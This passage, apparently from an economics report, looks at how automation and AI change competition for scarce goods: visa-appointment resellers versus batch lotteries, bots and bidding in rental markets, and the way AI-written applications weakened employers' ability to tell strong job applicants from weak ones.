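If four of the five people seeking appointments got one at random for free, the five would gain 300 points in total on average. With the reseller in the market, they gain about 73. Most of the difference is the roughly 220 points they pay him, 150 of which he spends on the cost of being a reseller. His customers value their appointments more than the average person does, at 80 points compared with 75. But because some appointments go unused, the total value of those used falls slightly, from 300 to about 294.

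Resale can pay even when there are enough appointments for everyone, because the reseller creates the shortage by booking them all. If three people each need an appointment and four are available, he can book all four, sell three at 50 each and exactly cover his costs.

### What the lottery changes

The batch lottery that Hakimov and colleagues propose allows one application per identity. Cancelled appointments go into the next batch instead of returning to the site immediately. The lottery resembles the frequent batch auctions that economists have proposed to end the speed race on stock exchanges, but it picks winners at random.

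Suppose again that five people want four appointments, and two of them hire the reseller. If he enters only their names, there are five applications, each with an 80 per cent chance, and he can expect to sell 1.6 appointments on average. If he adds five false names, there are ten applications, each with a 40 per cent chance, and his expected sales fall to 0.8. The false names may win appointments, but he cannot pass those appointments to his customers. So once he has any customers, his best plan is to enter only their names.

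A customer who hires the reseller then has the same 80 per cent chance as someone who applies directly, but has to pay him if she wins. Nobody has a reason to hire him, and he stays out because he foresees this.

A reseller with no customers, however, loses nothing by entering millions of false names, so he could threaten to do so unless somebody buys. With ten million false entries, five real applicants would have almost no chance of an appointment. A single purchase would remove the threat, because the reseller would then want his customer to win. This outcome can also be an equilibrium, but each applicant would rather somebody else paid, and on average only about one does.

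One sale will rarely cover the reseller's costs. The 2019 draft of the paper dismissed the idea that it could as unrealistic. The published version proves that when applicants outnumber appointments, the reseller's expected revenue can't exceed 55 per cent of the highest value anyone places on an appointment. If entering costs more than that, the reseller stays out in every equilibrium. In the experiment, the bound was 55 points and entering cost 150 points.

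Neither part of the remedy works alone. If the office ties every appointment permanently to a name but keeps first come, first served, a reseller can no longer book first and find customers later. He can still collect customers' details in advance and book for them faster than they could themselves. People who apply on their own still lose out, so they still pay him. Cancellation checkers for British driving tests worked in much this way. Britain has tried to remove the reseller by making third-party booking illegal, but it has not removed his speed advantage. The ban therefore depends on DVSA being able to tell a learner from a program using her details with her permission, and a ticked box is weak evidence that the learner is booking for herself.

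A lottery whose winners can transfer their appointments fails too, because the reseller can flood it with false names and sell what he wins.

### The experiment

Hakimov and colleagues tested the two rules on 240 people at the Technical University of Berlin, in 40 fixed groups of one reseller and five people seeking appointments. Each round had four appointments. All five seekers wanted one when demand was high, and only three did when it was low. Every group played 40 rounds in blocks of five. They started with first come, first served under high demand, then played the same rule under low demand, then the lottery under high and low demand. They then repeated the sequence.

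A reseller paid 150 points to enter a round and could charge 15 to 85 points for an appointment. At the end, the experimenters paid participants money for the points they had earned in one randomly chosen block.

The results below come from each group's second time through the sequence, after everyone had tried all four situations. The profit figures count a reseller who stayed out as earning zero. The last column is adjusted because only four of five people can win when demand is high.

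| Rule and demand | Resellers who entered | Reseller's average profit | Average gain per person seeking an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, five people | 79% | 22.8 | 37 |
| First come, first served, three people | 47% | about −20 | 55 |
| Lottery, five people | 20.5% | −22.7 | 69 |
| Lottery, three people | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

The points in the last two columns are from the 2019 draft, where the lottery is called the "deferred" system; in the published version it is the "batch" system. The American Economic Association's summary of the published version shows profits in euros, but in both versions resellers made money only when demand was high and booking was first come, first served. The entry rates also match those in IPP's summary, although the 47 and 20.5 per cent figures are swapped in its chart caption. A point was worth 2 cents in the draft and 1.5 cents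 in the published instructions, which doesn't affect the comparison.

Resellers quickly learned to stay out of the lottery. In the first lottery round with high demand, 29 of the 40 entered, and in the last only six did. When first come, first served returned in rounds 21 to 30, Hakimov and colleagues found that resellers entered about as often as they had at the start. This is good evidence that the rule itself drove their decisions. Without those rounds, the decline might have been because resellers were tired of losing money, since the lottery always came after first come, first served.

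People seeking appointments refused to buy more often than the model predicted. Under first come, first served, they refused in about a quarter of the cases where the price was below what the appointment was worth to them, giving up an average of 16 to 18 points each time. Some may have hoped that the reseller would leave an appointment free, while others may have wanted to punish him. These refusals partly explain why the reseller earned 22.8 points instead of the predicted 70.3, but they didn't drive resellers away. People became more likely to buy after a round in which the reseller had booked everything.

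When demand was high, about 90 per cent of appointments went to real people under both the lottery and first come, first served. The rest were wasted, under first come, first served because some people wouldn't pay the resellers, and under the lottery because a few resellers still entered with false names. When demand was low, the lottery filled about 95 per cent of appointments, compared with 80 to 85 per cent under first come, first served.

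Resale steered appointments towards people who valued them more, but only slightly. If people are ranked from 1 (valued an appointment most) to 5 (valued it least), a random draw would give winners an average rank of 3. In rounds where all four appointments went to real people, the average was 2.88 under first come, first served and 3.01 under the lottery.

The Berlin laboratory experiment couldn't reproduce a Syrian family's need for a visa, since a student who lost a round gave up at most about two euros. Desperate people would probably boycott resellers less, so first come, first served would perform worse than it did in the experiment. The experiment also assumed that identity checks work perfectly.

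### Deposits and waiting lists

A simpler idea is to charge a deposit and refund it when the person turns up. Many restaurants do something similar by taking card details. The published version of the paper formally analyses deposits in a variant where the reseller books under false names and loses the deposit each time he moves a booking to a customer.

In the paper's example, 20 people compete for 15 appointments, which they value at between 10 and 100. The entry cost is 100 and the deposit is 2. The reseller still enters, charges 28 per appointment, sells about 14 and makes an expected profit of 259. Someone who values an appointment at 36 has a 21 per cent chance of getting one if she applies directly and a 97 per cent chance if she buys from the reseller, so even she does slightly better by buying.

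The deposit stops the reseller from holding appointments he can't sell. In this model, that keeps him out of the market if there are enough appointments for everyone. It would also help restaurants avoid empty tables. When demand is high, a small deposit becomes another business expense for him. A large one might deter him, but it would also deter applicants who can't spare the money, which conflicts with the aim of keeping appointments open to everyone by making them free.

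Under the lottery, even a small deposit makes it expensive for a reseller to carry out a threat to flood the draw. Staying out is then his only equilibrium choice, whatever his entry cost.

A waiting list would also defeat resellers, because when they cancel a place, everyone behind it moves up by one, so they can't pass it to a customer. But people join waiting lists long before they need anything. Hakimov and colleagues mention the queue for rented flats in Stockholm, where waits have reached 20 years and parents sign up their newborn children.

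### Where the lottery runs into trouble

Tying entries to real people is hard at large events. FIFA used a similar draw for the 2018 World Cup, and resale continued. Organisers often announce identity checks and then don't carry them out, because checks are expensive and nobody wants empty seats. The singer Raye had a related problem when her registration list was flooded. Checking a few people at random and turning away those whose names don't match their tickets would be cheaper, but to deter resale the checks would need to be frequent or backed by a further penalty. If the stadium checks one person in ten, a fan who would pay $200 for a safe ticket might still pay about $180 for a risky one.

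Public offices are better placed to check identities, since they have to look at people's papers anyway. But a check at the appointment catches a false entry only after it has taken a place from someone else. In the experiment, resellers who entered the high-demand lottery submitted ten or more applications in 41 per cent of cases, although they couldn't sell what they won. A malicious person could do the same to a real office. Checking identities when people enter the lottery, or charging a deposit, would reduce the damage.

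Delay is a more serious problem for some applicants. A daily draw adds little to a wait of several months. But IPP suggests weekly batches for residence appointments at French prefectures, the local offices of the state, where a run of unlucky draws could matter a great deal. If applicants have a 20 per cent chance in each draw, about one in nine will still have no appointment after ten weeks. If someone cancels the day before, the place will also probably go unused unless the next draw is very soon.

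The office can give extra lottery tickets to people who have waited longest or whose need is urgent. Waiting time is easy to record, but someone has to read claims of urgency, and more people will make them if they improve the odds. Berlin's immigration office offers an urgent certificate that serves as a kind of temporary residence permit in some cases. This may help people whose papers are about to expire more than a better chance in the draw would.

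Identity rules can also shut out people the office is meant to serve. A system that accepts only a valid residence card excludes anyone applying for their first one. Accepting passports helps, but some refugees have none, so the office would need another way to give each of them exactly one entry. People without internet access have trouble under either rule.

A register of applicants can also protect them. In some French prefectures, appointments are so scarce that foreigners go to court to get one, and they have to show that they tried the website for weeks without success. A lottery entry would give them proof that they tried. But the lottery would also give the prefecture a list of applicants before the draw, and IPP warns that officials could use that list to sort people.

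People may still pay someone to enter the lottery for them. A client who doesn't speak the language or can't follow the form gets help for her money, and a single entry in her name leaves other applicants no worse off than if she had filled in the form herself. Paying a reseller who has taken every appointment is quite different. A fixed ban on helpers, like the British one, would also remove the useful ones.

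Helpers can still improve a client's odds over time by entering every draw. With a 20 per cent chance each week, someone who enters ten draws has an 89 per cent chance of winning at least once, while someone who remembers only five has a 67 per cent chance. A booking assistant that enters automatically would give its owner that advantage. If everybody had one, the advantage would disappear, and each draw would include more people with only a slight interest in winning. An office could ask people to confirm each week that they still want an appointment, but software can do that for them too.

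## Rented homes: automated enquiries and bidding

A landlord cares a great deal about who moves in, whereas a visa office has little reason to care which applicant gets an appointment. Where flats are scarce, renters therefore compete first on speed and then on their suitability as tenants. Hundreds of people reply to a listing, and the landlord reads some of the replies, invites a few people to a viewing and chooses one. Software can help a renter get her message read, but it helps much less when the landlord compares applicants' payslips.

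HOWOGE, one of Berlin's public housing companies, often receives several hundred enquiries for a single flat, according to the city government's reply to a parliamentary question, Laatsch's *Nur das Los entscheidet?* (2025). Gewobag, another public landlord, had 74,147 active search alerts on its website in June 2026, according to the reply to Brinker and Laatsch's *Wohnraum der landeseigenen Wohnungsunternehmen und die Kooperationsvereinbarung* (2026). It let 3,679 homes in all of 2025. One person can set up several alerts, so fewer people are competing than these figures suggest.

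### Alerts and automatic enquiries

The simplest tools watch listing sites and alert renters to suitable homes. *Flathunter*, a free program, checks several German sites and sends new listings to a messaging app, according to its GitHub page. Berliner Morgenpost's *Wohnungssuche per App* (2026) reports that Immobot, a Berlin app that searches the big German property sites together, had more than 40,000 downloads within a few months of its launch.

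In the Netherlands, Stekkies charges €29.95 for one month of rental alerts, or about €50 for three. The company claims in *Responding Quickly to a Rental Property* that it scans more than 1,000 sites every minute and sends an alert within 12 seconds on average. Renters still have to write to the landlord themselves, as its competitor Findify points out in *Rentbird vs Stekkies*.

Other programs also send the enquiry. Ecosyste.ms' *berlin-apartments-lambda-public* entry lists a 2018 project that sent the landlord an application whenever a new flat appeared on ImmoScout24, a large German listing site. In *Wohnungsbot*, Schöll (2019) presented a free program that automated the scrolling, typing and applying. He wanted to push the work of flat-hunting back onto landlords, and wondered whether enough users could bring ordinary flat-hunting to a halt, as attackers bring down a website by flooding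 it with requests.

Automatic enquiries are now cheap to buy. *ImmoScout24 Apply Bot*, sold by clearpath, costs $0.25 for each application sent, or $50 for 200. The renter supplies the text as a template. These tools are mostly bots, not AI agents. In a German survey by the industry association Bitkom, only 2 per cent of respondents had ever tried looking for a home through an AI chatbot.

### What being early is worth

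Suppose 200 people reply to a listing, and the landlord reads the first 20 replies and picks one of those people at random. If everyone is equally quick, each person has a 10 per cent chance of having their reply read and a 0.5 per cent chance of getting the flat. If 40 people have alerts and all reply before anyone else, each has a 50 per cent chance of having their reply read and a 2.5 per cent chance of getting the flat, while the other 160 have no chance. As with the concert seats, the advantage disappears once all 200 have alerts.

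Real landlords don't pick at random, and a renter whose income is too low gains nothing by being first. Alerts most help renters whom a landlord would accept but whose messages might otherwise go unread. Landlords have little reason to stop the race to reply first, because a landlord who finds a good tenant among the first 20 replies loses very little by ignoring the other 180. A restaurant, by contrast, loses money when resellers leave tables empty.

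The assumption that landlords read only the earliest replies comes largely from businesses that sell tools for replying quickly. Stekkies tells customers on one page that landlords often consider only the first 10 to 20 of about 100 applicants, and on another that they consider the first 30. The company also cites speed tests, but these measure when an alert arrives, not who gets a home. Schöll reports that his own bot worked for him. None of this evidence comes from an independent study or compares similar renters with and without the tools, so it can't show who gains or loses a home because of them.

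### Random invitations in Berlin

Berlin's public landlords have largely removed the advantage of replying first. They collect the enquiries for a flat and randomly choose whom to invite. The landlord degewo has done this since 2020, and Gewobag and WBM since 2022. WBM says this also lets it leave listings online for longer.

At HOWOGE, people who still want the flat after the viewing give details of their household and income. The company checks whether these fit the flat, then asks for documents. If several applicants are equally suitable, it draws lots again.

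Five of the companies that draw their viewing invitations at random let a total of about 17,400 homes in 2025, according to the reply to Schenker's *Wohnungsinserate der Landeseigenen Wohnungsunternehmen* (2026). They let some of these homes through separate channels, such as programmes for homeless people.

The draw favours anyone who can enter it more than once. In 2022 HOWOGE asked applicants for a name and an email address, plus details of a housing permit if the flat required one, according to the reply to Rogat's *ADM-System im Bewerbungsprozess bei den landeseigenen Wohnungsgenossenschaften* (2022). GitHub's *WBMBOT_v2* page offers a bot that checks WBM's site every three minutes and applies once for every email address its user supplies.

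If 300 people enquire and WBM draws 15 for a viewing, each has a 5 per cent chance. Someone with ten entries would have about a 40 per cent chance. All ten entries lead to the same real person, who can show her own papers, whereas false names are useless to a reseller in the visa lottery. It isn't clear how many duplicates reach the draw. WBM says only that data-protection rules prevent it from removing every duplicate from its register of people looking for flats.

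The companies estimate that between 30 and 60 per cent of people who win an invitation to a viewing attend, according to the reply to Luhmann's *Teilnahmequoten, Auswahlverfahren und Verwaltungsaufwand bei Wohnungsbesichtigungen der LWU* (2026). At those rates, a company has to invite between 17 and 33 people to get ten to a viewing. The low attendance may be partly due to how easy it is to enquire, but people also find other flats or lose interest when they look at the location.

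### Screening the replies

A landlord who doesn't want to draw lots can use software to sort the replies. Berlin's public housing companies automatically check some formal criteria before a viewing, such as household size and whether the applicant has the right permit. For data-protection reasons, they leave proof of income and credit records until after the viewing.

Software that scores people carries more risk. Haufe's *Wie KI die Wohnungsvergabe verändert und wo Risiken liegen* reports that SafeRent, an American screening company, paid $2.3 million in 2024 in a dispute over scores that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Carolin Klein, a German lawyer quoted in the article, warns that addresses and language patterns can stand in for ethnic origin. Germany's anti-discrimination agency handled nearly 500 housing cases in 2025, but it doesn't record how many involved software.

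The Australian consumer group CHOICE argues that, in a tight market, renters can hardly avoid the application platforms that real estate agents choose, even if they worry about how those platforms use their data.

Landlords can also avoid large numbers of automated enquiries by letting to someone they know. In a survey commissioned for ImmoScout24's *Viele Wohnungen verschwinden im Graumarkt* (2026), 74 per cent of respondents thought personal contacts were decisive in finding a home. The survey measured people's beliefs, and ImmoScout24's business is open listings. If landlords do respond to automated enquiries by letting to people they know, newcomers to a city will lose most.

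### Paying for contact, and paying for nothing

Some listing sites charge renters for access. According to clearpath, some ImmoScout24 listings accept enquiries only from people with a paid subscription called Mieter+. A fee reduces the number of enquiries, which helps the landlord, but it also makes renters pay for a chance at a flat they probably won't get.

Dubious services can exploit renters' hurry. The Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, found that people often don't realise that many rental sites only search for listings and don't act as letting agents (*rental websites that only offer a search service must be clear*). It requires the sites to explain this and to make clear whether homes are still available. Stekkies describes sites that charge renters to contact a landlord and only then reveal that the flat has gone. In Berlin, a consumer centre warned about a service that could leave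 flat-hunters with a bill and no flat (Färber, 2026, *Rechnung statt Wohnung*).

A renter who stops to check a listing may lose a real flat to someone who didn't, so fear of being late makes people easier to cheat. These warnings don't show how often such fraud happens or whether alert tools have made it more common.

### Competing with money

Rentberry, a San Francisco company that launched in 2016, let renters compete on price. A landlord suggested a rent, and applicants submitted credit reports and made offers. Planetizen explained that they could see the highest offer and the number of bidders, then raise their own bids until the listing closed. The landlord could choose any applicant, so a high bid improved an application but did not guarantee the flat. According to Inman (2016), the successful renter paid Rentberry $25.

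The best argument for open bidding is that renters already bid in secret. A 2016 report by the consumer authority in the Australian state of Victoria estimated that one tenant in five offered more than the advertised rent, sometimes by $100 a week, according to LSJ. A renter who can't see other offers may add $100 when $10 would have been enough. With open bids, she can see what she has to beat and stop when the price is too high. Bidding also gives a chance to someone who badly wants a flat but saw the listing late.

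Tenant groups feared that seeing other people's offers would lead everyone to bid higher. Experts have disagreed about this. New South Wales considered a law in 2023 that would have made landlords tell the other applicants about a higher offer, but dropped the idea. A tenancy expert at the University of New South Wales, quoted by Medianet (2023), thought disclosure might have discouraged such offers a little.

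A stronger objection to open bidding is that it moves money from tenants to landlords. A flat usually has no reseller whose profit the bidding could take, so the tenant bears the higher rent for as long as it is charged. An extra $100 a week costs the tenant $5,200 a year and adds no flats to the city. Local rent control did not protect tenants in California, because state law stops cities from limiting the rent on newly vacant homes, as San Jose Inside's *Property Auction Startup Rentberry Angers Tenants* explains.

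Rentberry told landlords to expect about 5 per cent more rent, and its chief executive later told Your Mortgage that tenants saved about 5.12 per cent. Neither figure shows what the same homes would have rented for without the platform, so they don't settle whether it raises or lowers rents. A saving measured against the landlord's suggested rent can just mean that the suggestion was too high.

Rentberry's planned fee also gave it a stake in the agreed rent. According to Business Insider, the company intended in 2017 to charge whichever side got the better deal 25 per cent of the monthly difference between the posted and agreed rents. If a renter offered $100 a month above the posted rent, Rentberry would earn $300 a year instead of a one-off $25. Policygenius' *Could rent bidding startups send rents skyrocketing?* concludes that Rentberry would want rents to rise. The fee rewarded a change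 in either direction, but where flats are scarce most changes are likely to be upwards.

### Laws against rental bidding

Governments have mostly regulated the bidding itself, whether or not it happens on a platform. The main distinction is between asking for a higher offer and accepting one that a renter volunteers. Software that advises landlords on rents is a separate problem.

| Place | Main dates in force | Landlord asks for more | Landlord accepts an unprompted offer |
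|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | December 2022 for agents; 3 August 2023 for landlords and application platforms | Illegal | Legal |
| Queensland | 6 June 2024 for the full ban | Illegal | Illegal |
| England | 1 May 2026 | Illegal | Illegal |

In New South Wales, it is illegal to ask applicants whether they would like to offer more rent, even through an online form, according to the NSW Government's *Advertising and rent bidding on rental properties*. Queensland had an earlier ban on asking for more, but in CHOICE's *Is it the beginning of the end for rent bidding?*, the head of Tenants Queensland said it was "hard to know if it made any difference". The state's newer law also stops landlords from accepting more rent in advance than the legal limit, according to the Queensland Government's *Better rent protections*. Without that rule, a renter with savings could outbid others by paying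 more upfront rather than offering a higher weekly rent.

The Renters' Rights Act 2025 bans rental bidding in England. Landlords and agents have to advertise a specific rent and can't ask for, encourage or accept more, as Reeds Rains' *The Renters' Rights Act 2025* explains. They also can't take rent before the tenancy agreement is signed, according to Crawley Borough Council's *Landlord's guide to letting in the private rental sector*.

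### What happened to bids and rents

The most useful evidence comes from New South Wales, where officials compared advertised rents with the rents recorded when tenants lodged their deposits. According to NSW Fair Trading's *Rent Bidding in NSW Insights Report*, tenants paid more than the advertised rent in about 12 per cent of tenancies from 2015 to 2020. The share peaked at 22 per cent in the tight market of 2022 to 2024. The agency concluded that bidding was probably a symptom of rising rents rather than their cause.

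Patterson Ross (2025), in *What did we learn about Rent Bidding?*, agreed with that conclusion on behalf of the state's tenants' union. He was less convinced that the ban had caused the fall in bidding after late 2022. Bidding tends to rise and fall with rent growth, so a cooling market could explain much of the decline. More than 10 per cent of tenancies still began above the advertised rent, probably because renters were still free to offer more.

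The state's real estate institute claimed the ban had backfired because the publicity taught renters to offer more, according to Flat Chat's *Rent bidding ban has backfired, say RE agents*. Overbidding later fell, which doesn't support a lasting effect, although the publicity may still have influenced some renters.

The ban changed advertisements. NSW Fair Trading reports 99 per cent compliance in listings, after inspections and fines. It is harder to know what agents say at viewings. One renter told CHOICE, in *Rent bidding is now illegal, but tenants say it's still happening*, that he felt he had to bid but didn't report the agent, who would be managing his new home. The maximum on-the-spot fine was $1,100, while an extra $50 a week earns the landlord $2,600 a year.

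Landlords can also respond by advertising a higher rent and accepting less if nobody will pay it. About 15 per cent of homes in the latest New South Wales figures went for less than the advertised rent, which is consistent with this strategy but also with a falling market. England's stricter ban began only in May 2026, too recently to separate its effect on rents from other changes. Where landlords obey the ban, renters can no longer win by offering more, so a quick reply and a strong application matter more than before.

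## Job applications after the cost of writing one fell

Employers compare applicants before choosing one, so applying first helps only if the employer stops reading early. Automation helps job-seekers mainly by letting them apply for more jobs and by making each application look better. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines a sample of coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short pieces of remote work. Half of the applications arrived within about 11 minutes of the posting before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within about 9 minutes afterwards. The average number of applications per job rose much more, from 29 to 63.

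Employers ignored most of the extra applications. Galdin and Silbert estimate from records of employers' clicks that they considered about 12 applications per job before ChatGPT and 17 afterwards. An application's chance of winning the job fell by more than half.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

Good figures for ordinary jobs are scarce. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) cites a 2025 LinkedIn report that applications had risen by 45 per cent in a year. According to The State of AI, a headhunter told CNBC that a popular role draws 300 to 500 applicants in its first three days, and sometimes over 1,000 in a single weekend. A typical vacancy probably gets far fewer.

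More than half of job-seekers use language models in their applications, according to a 2024 estimate cited by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues in *Labor Market Signals*. Recruiters surveyed for the paper guessed that 61 per cent did. On Freelancer, about 14 per cent of the later applications in Galdin and Silbert's sample came from the site's AI writing tool, but no one knows how many workers pasted in text from ChatGPT.

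Applications per vacancy can also rise without any AI. In the earlier example, 1,000 job-seekers sent 5 applications each to 100 employers, so each employer received 50. If a slump leaves 80 employers hiring and 1,200 people looking for work, each employer receives 75, even though everyone still sends 5. If one-click application forms, which job sites offered well before ChatGPT, then lead everyone to send 10, the average rises to 150. Language models can add more applications by doing work the forms left to applicants, such as writing a letter or answering an employer's questions. LinkedIn's 45 per cent could include all three effects.

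On Freelancer, the number of people applying rose by 46 per cent between Galdin and Silbert's two periods, and the average person sent 23 per cent more applications. The second period was also slightly shorter and had 17 per cent fewer postings. Only roughly a quarter of the rise in applications per job therefore came from individuals applying more often, and the rest came from more applicants for each job.

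AI may have attracted some of those extra applicants by helping them write proposals or do the coding. The share of applicants who had never won a job on the site rose from 71 to 84 per cent. But people also look for freelance work when they can't find a permanent job, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Why a costly letter can be useful

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an action can reveal a worker's ability even if it produces nothing useful. The action has to be easier for able workers than for others.

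Suppose an employer has one job to fill and ten applicants, two strong and eight weak. A strong worker would produce work worth $500 and a weak one $200, but the employer can't tell them apart. The job is worth $100 to whoever gets it. A letter tailored to the job takes $20 of effort from a strong worker, who quickly sees what the job needs, and $40 from a weak one.

The employer picks at random among the people who send tailored letters. Both strong workers write one, because a 50 per cent chance of a $100 job is worth $50 and the letter costs them $20. If a weak worker also wrote one, his one-in-three chance would be worth about $33, less than the $40 the letter would cost him. He therefore doesn't write one, and the employer always hires a strong worker.

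If a language model lets any applicant produce an equally good letter with $1 worth of effort, all ten applicants send one, and the employer again has to choose at random from the whole group.

| | Letter takes effort | Letter costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicant's chance of the job | 50% | 10% |
| Weak applicant's chance of the job | 0% | 10% |
| Average value of the work done | $500 | $260 |
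| Total spent on letters | $40 | $10 |

A strong applicant's expected gain, after paying for the letter, falls from $30 to $9, while a weak applicant's rises from $0 to $9. Applicants as a group gain, because they spend less on letters and one of them still gets the job. The employer loses $240 on average. An applicant who stops sending letters risks rejection by an employer who still expects one.

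In the example, the employer has no other information. Real employers also see work histories and can interview people, so the damage depends on how much they had relied on letters.

### What employers would pay for a tailored proposal

Galdin and Silbert measured this reliance using about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer between January 2021 and July 2024. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. Proposals averaged 89 words before ChatGPT. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score the proposals on nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the job post and understood the task. Questions about tailoring to the job counted double. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring.

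Galdin and Silbert also looked at how employers chose between workers with different prices and proposals. Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation, a measure of how much scores typically vary, helped a worker as much as cutting her price by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, it helped only as much as a $14.85 cut. Scores had also become more spread out, so one standard deviation covered more points. Their estimates imply that the value of one extra point fell by a larger percentage, from about $9.20 to $3.30.

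Employers had good reason to value tailoring before ChatGPT. Workers who spent longer on a proposal usually got higher scores, and among those who won the job, the ones who had put in more effort were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. But among proposals written by the site's AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. An AI-written proposal that took a minute scored about 11 out of 18, compared with about 5.5 for a one-minute proposal before ChatGPT.

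Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19 per cent less often and workers from the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent.

The combined gain to workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent, because employers hired less able workers but paid them less, and workers saved the effort of writing. The most able workers lost a good deal, however. They tended to ask for more money, so when they could no longer show their ability, they lost jobs to cheaper rivals.

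The simulation probably overstates how far the real market had moved by 2024, since employers were still willing to pay something for a tailored proposal. It also leaves out other ways AI may have changed the work, such as making weaker coders more productive.

### What happened when Freelancer launched its own tool

On 19 April 2023, without advance notice, Freelancer launched the AI Bid Writer, which drafts a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile with one click. Only workers on membership plans costing at least $8.95 a month could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui and colleagues studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023.

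The study measured tailoring by how many important words a proposal shared with the job post, and compared how this changed among workers with and without access to the AI drafting tool. Access raised tailoring by 19 per cent on average, even though workers with access used the tool for fewer than one in five of their applications. Using it raised tailoring by about 160 per cent. Workers who had previously written generic proposals improved most. Workers submitted more than three-quarters of the AI drafts within a minute of requesting them.

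The benefit to individual workers was less certain. Access seemed to raise a worker's chance of a callback (the employer starting a private chat) by about 5 per cent. But that estimate assumes the two groups of workers would otherwise have followed similar trends, and it didn't hold in a check that relaxed this assumption.

The clearest change was in how employers chose applicants. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 per cent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. In an earlier version of the paper, Cui and colleagues put the callback figure at 51 per cent.

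Workers who still wrote their own proposals were affected too. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36 per cent for proposals written without the site's tool, compared with 70 per cent for those written with it. Employers had begun to discount tailored proposals in general, so a worker who read the job post carefully and wrote her own reply got less credit for it. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted them the most.

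Employers relied more on reputation. The link between callbacks and a worker's record on the site strengthened by 22 per cent, although an earlier version of the paper put this at only 5 per cent. Galdin and Silbert's estimates support the larger shift. An increase of one standard deviation in reputation was worth about $28 to employers before ChatGPT and about $46 in 2024. This hurts newcomers, who have no record to show and can no longer make up for it with a good proposal.

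The 52 per cent figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. The study compares the whole market before and after the launch, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only five weeks earlier, so the site's tool may not have caused the whole change. The study also measures tailoring by counting shared words, which is a crude test. One AI-written proposal reproduced in the paper scored about five times the usual level, largely by repeating the employer's description of the job. An employer who ignored it may have done so because it contained very little.

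Cui and colleagues found no change in prices or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work. That fits the small overall loss Galdin and Silbert found. But Cui and colleagues followed the market for only about five months after the launch, and the site displays every worker's past reviews, which give employers an unusually good substitute for cover letters.

### Cover letters for graduate jobs

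First-time job-seekers have no such reviews. Abbas Nejad and colleagues recruited 137 students from Tilburg and Utrecht universities in spring 2024 and asked each to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. About half had a ten-minute lesson on prompting and could then use ChatGPT, which was blocked for the others. Two recruiters from the chosen firm then graded each letter without knowing about the two groups.

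The letters written with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher overall, and weaker letters gained most. With so few students, this result was only just distinguishable from chance. The recruiters were no more willing to interview the students who had used it.

The likely reason is that ChatGPT improved introductions and closing paragraphs, while recruiters' interest in an interview depended mostly on the section about motivation and on how clear the letter was. Most students asked ChatGPT for help with the motivation section, but this had little effect. The letters had nearly 40 per cent fewer language errors, but they were no clearer overall because they used longer words and were harder to read.

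In a second experiment, 401 recruiters from Britain and other European countries each graded five of the letters. Some recruiters knew only that a few of the letters had been written with ChatGPT, and they had to say which. They were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

Other recruiters, who were told exactly which letters had involved ChatGPT, gave the best letters written without it higher marks than the recruiters who had to guess did. Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that recruiters reward good human writing when they can be sure it is human. But the experiment used only 12 letters, and only two of them were both among the best and written without ChatGPT. The fully informed recruiters gave those two only slightly higher marks than recruiters who had heard nothing about ChatGPT did, and the difference could easily be chance.

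### Where the three studies agree

All three studies found that applications looked better, and the two that compared weaker and stronger writers found that the weaker ones gained most. Estimates of the overall economic loss are small. Abbas Nejad and colleagues calculate from their economic model that language models make the matching of graduates to firms at most 0.8 per cent less efficient, close to Galdin and Silbert's 1 per cent. Both figures depend heavily on the economic models' assumptions.

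The two studies differ on whether AI can imitate the part of an application that employers care about. On Freelancer, employers valued signs that the worker had understood the task, which the AI tool produced easily. The Dutch recruiters wanted a convincing personal motive, and ChatGPT did not improve that part of the letters. The type of writing may explain part of the difference, since a motive for joining Philips takes more explaining than a plan to fix a website. The students also used GPT-3.5, the free version at the time, and models are now far more capable. If the experiment were repeated today, the motivation sections might well be better and the letters even less useful to recruiters.

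The studies' findings on detection also differ. The European recruiters couldn't spot AI writing, but employers on Freelancer discounted tailoring most in proposals written with the tool. Perhaps employers who read dozens of proposals for one job notice that many share the same structure, a pattern that a recruiter reading only five letters couldn't see.

### Evidence that AI can improve hiring

Help with writing doesn't always make applications less informative. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen and Munyikwa, 2023; cited in later papers as Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton) describes an experiment with nearly half a million people on an online job market. A randomly chosen group got software that pointed out errors in their CVs and suggested corrections. Their CVs had fewer mistakes, and employers hired more people from this group. Cui and colleagues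 add that the employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired.

If good writing had mattered mainly as a sign of ability, we would expect the employers to have been disappointed. Errors may instead have hidden what applicants could do, so removing them made a CV easier to judge. This helps both a skilled programmer who writes poor English and her employer.

This result is compatible with the Freelancer studies because the software corrected text that applicants had already written, whereas a language model can supply an understanding of the task that the applicant doesn't have. The experiment also took place in 2021, before employers had reason to suspect that software had written the applications. Most participants came from countries where English isn't the main language, and the CVs were only about 70 words long, so corrections probably helped more than they would in the Dutch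 letters.

The experiment also compared people who had the software with people who didn't. Some of the extra people hired in the group with the software may have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without it, and those hires would not have raised total employment.

Employers can also use AI to gather information about applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel studied a recruitment firm that used an AI voice agent to interview applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications for 48 postings, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). It randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, the AI agent or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

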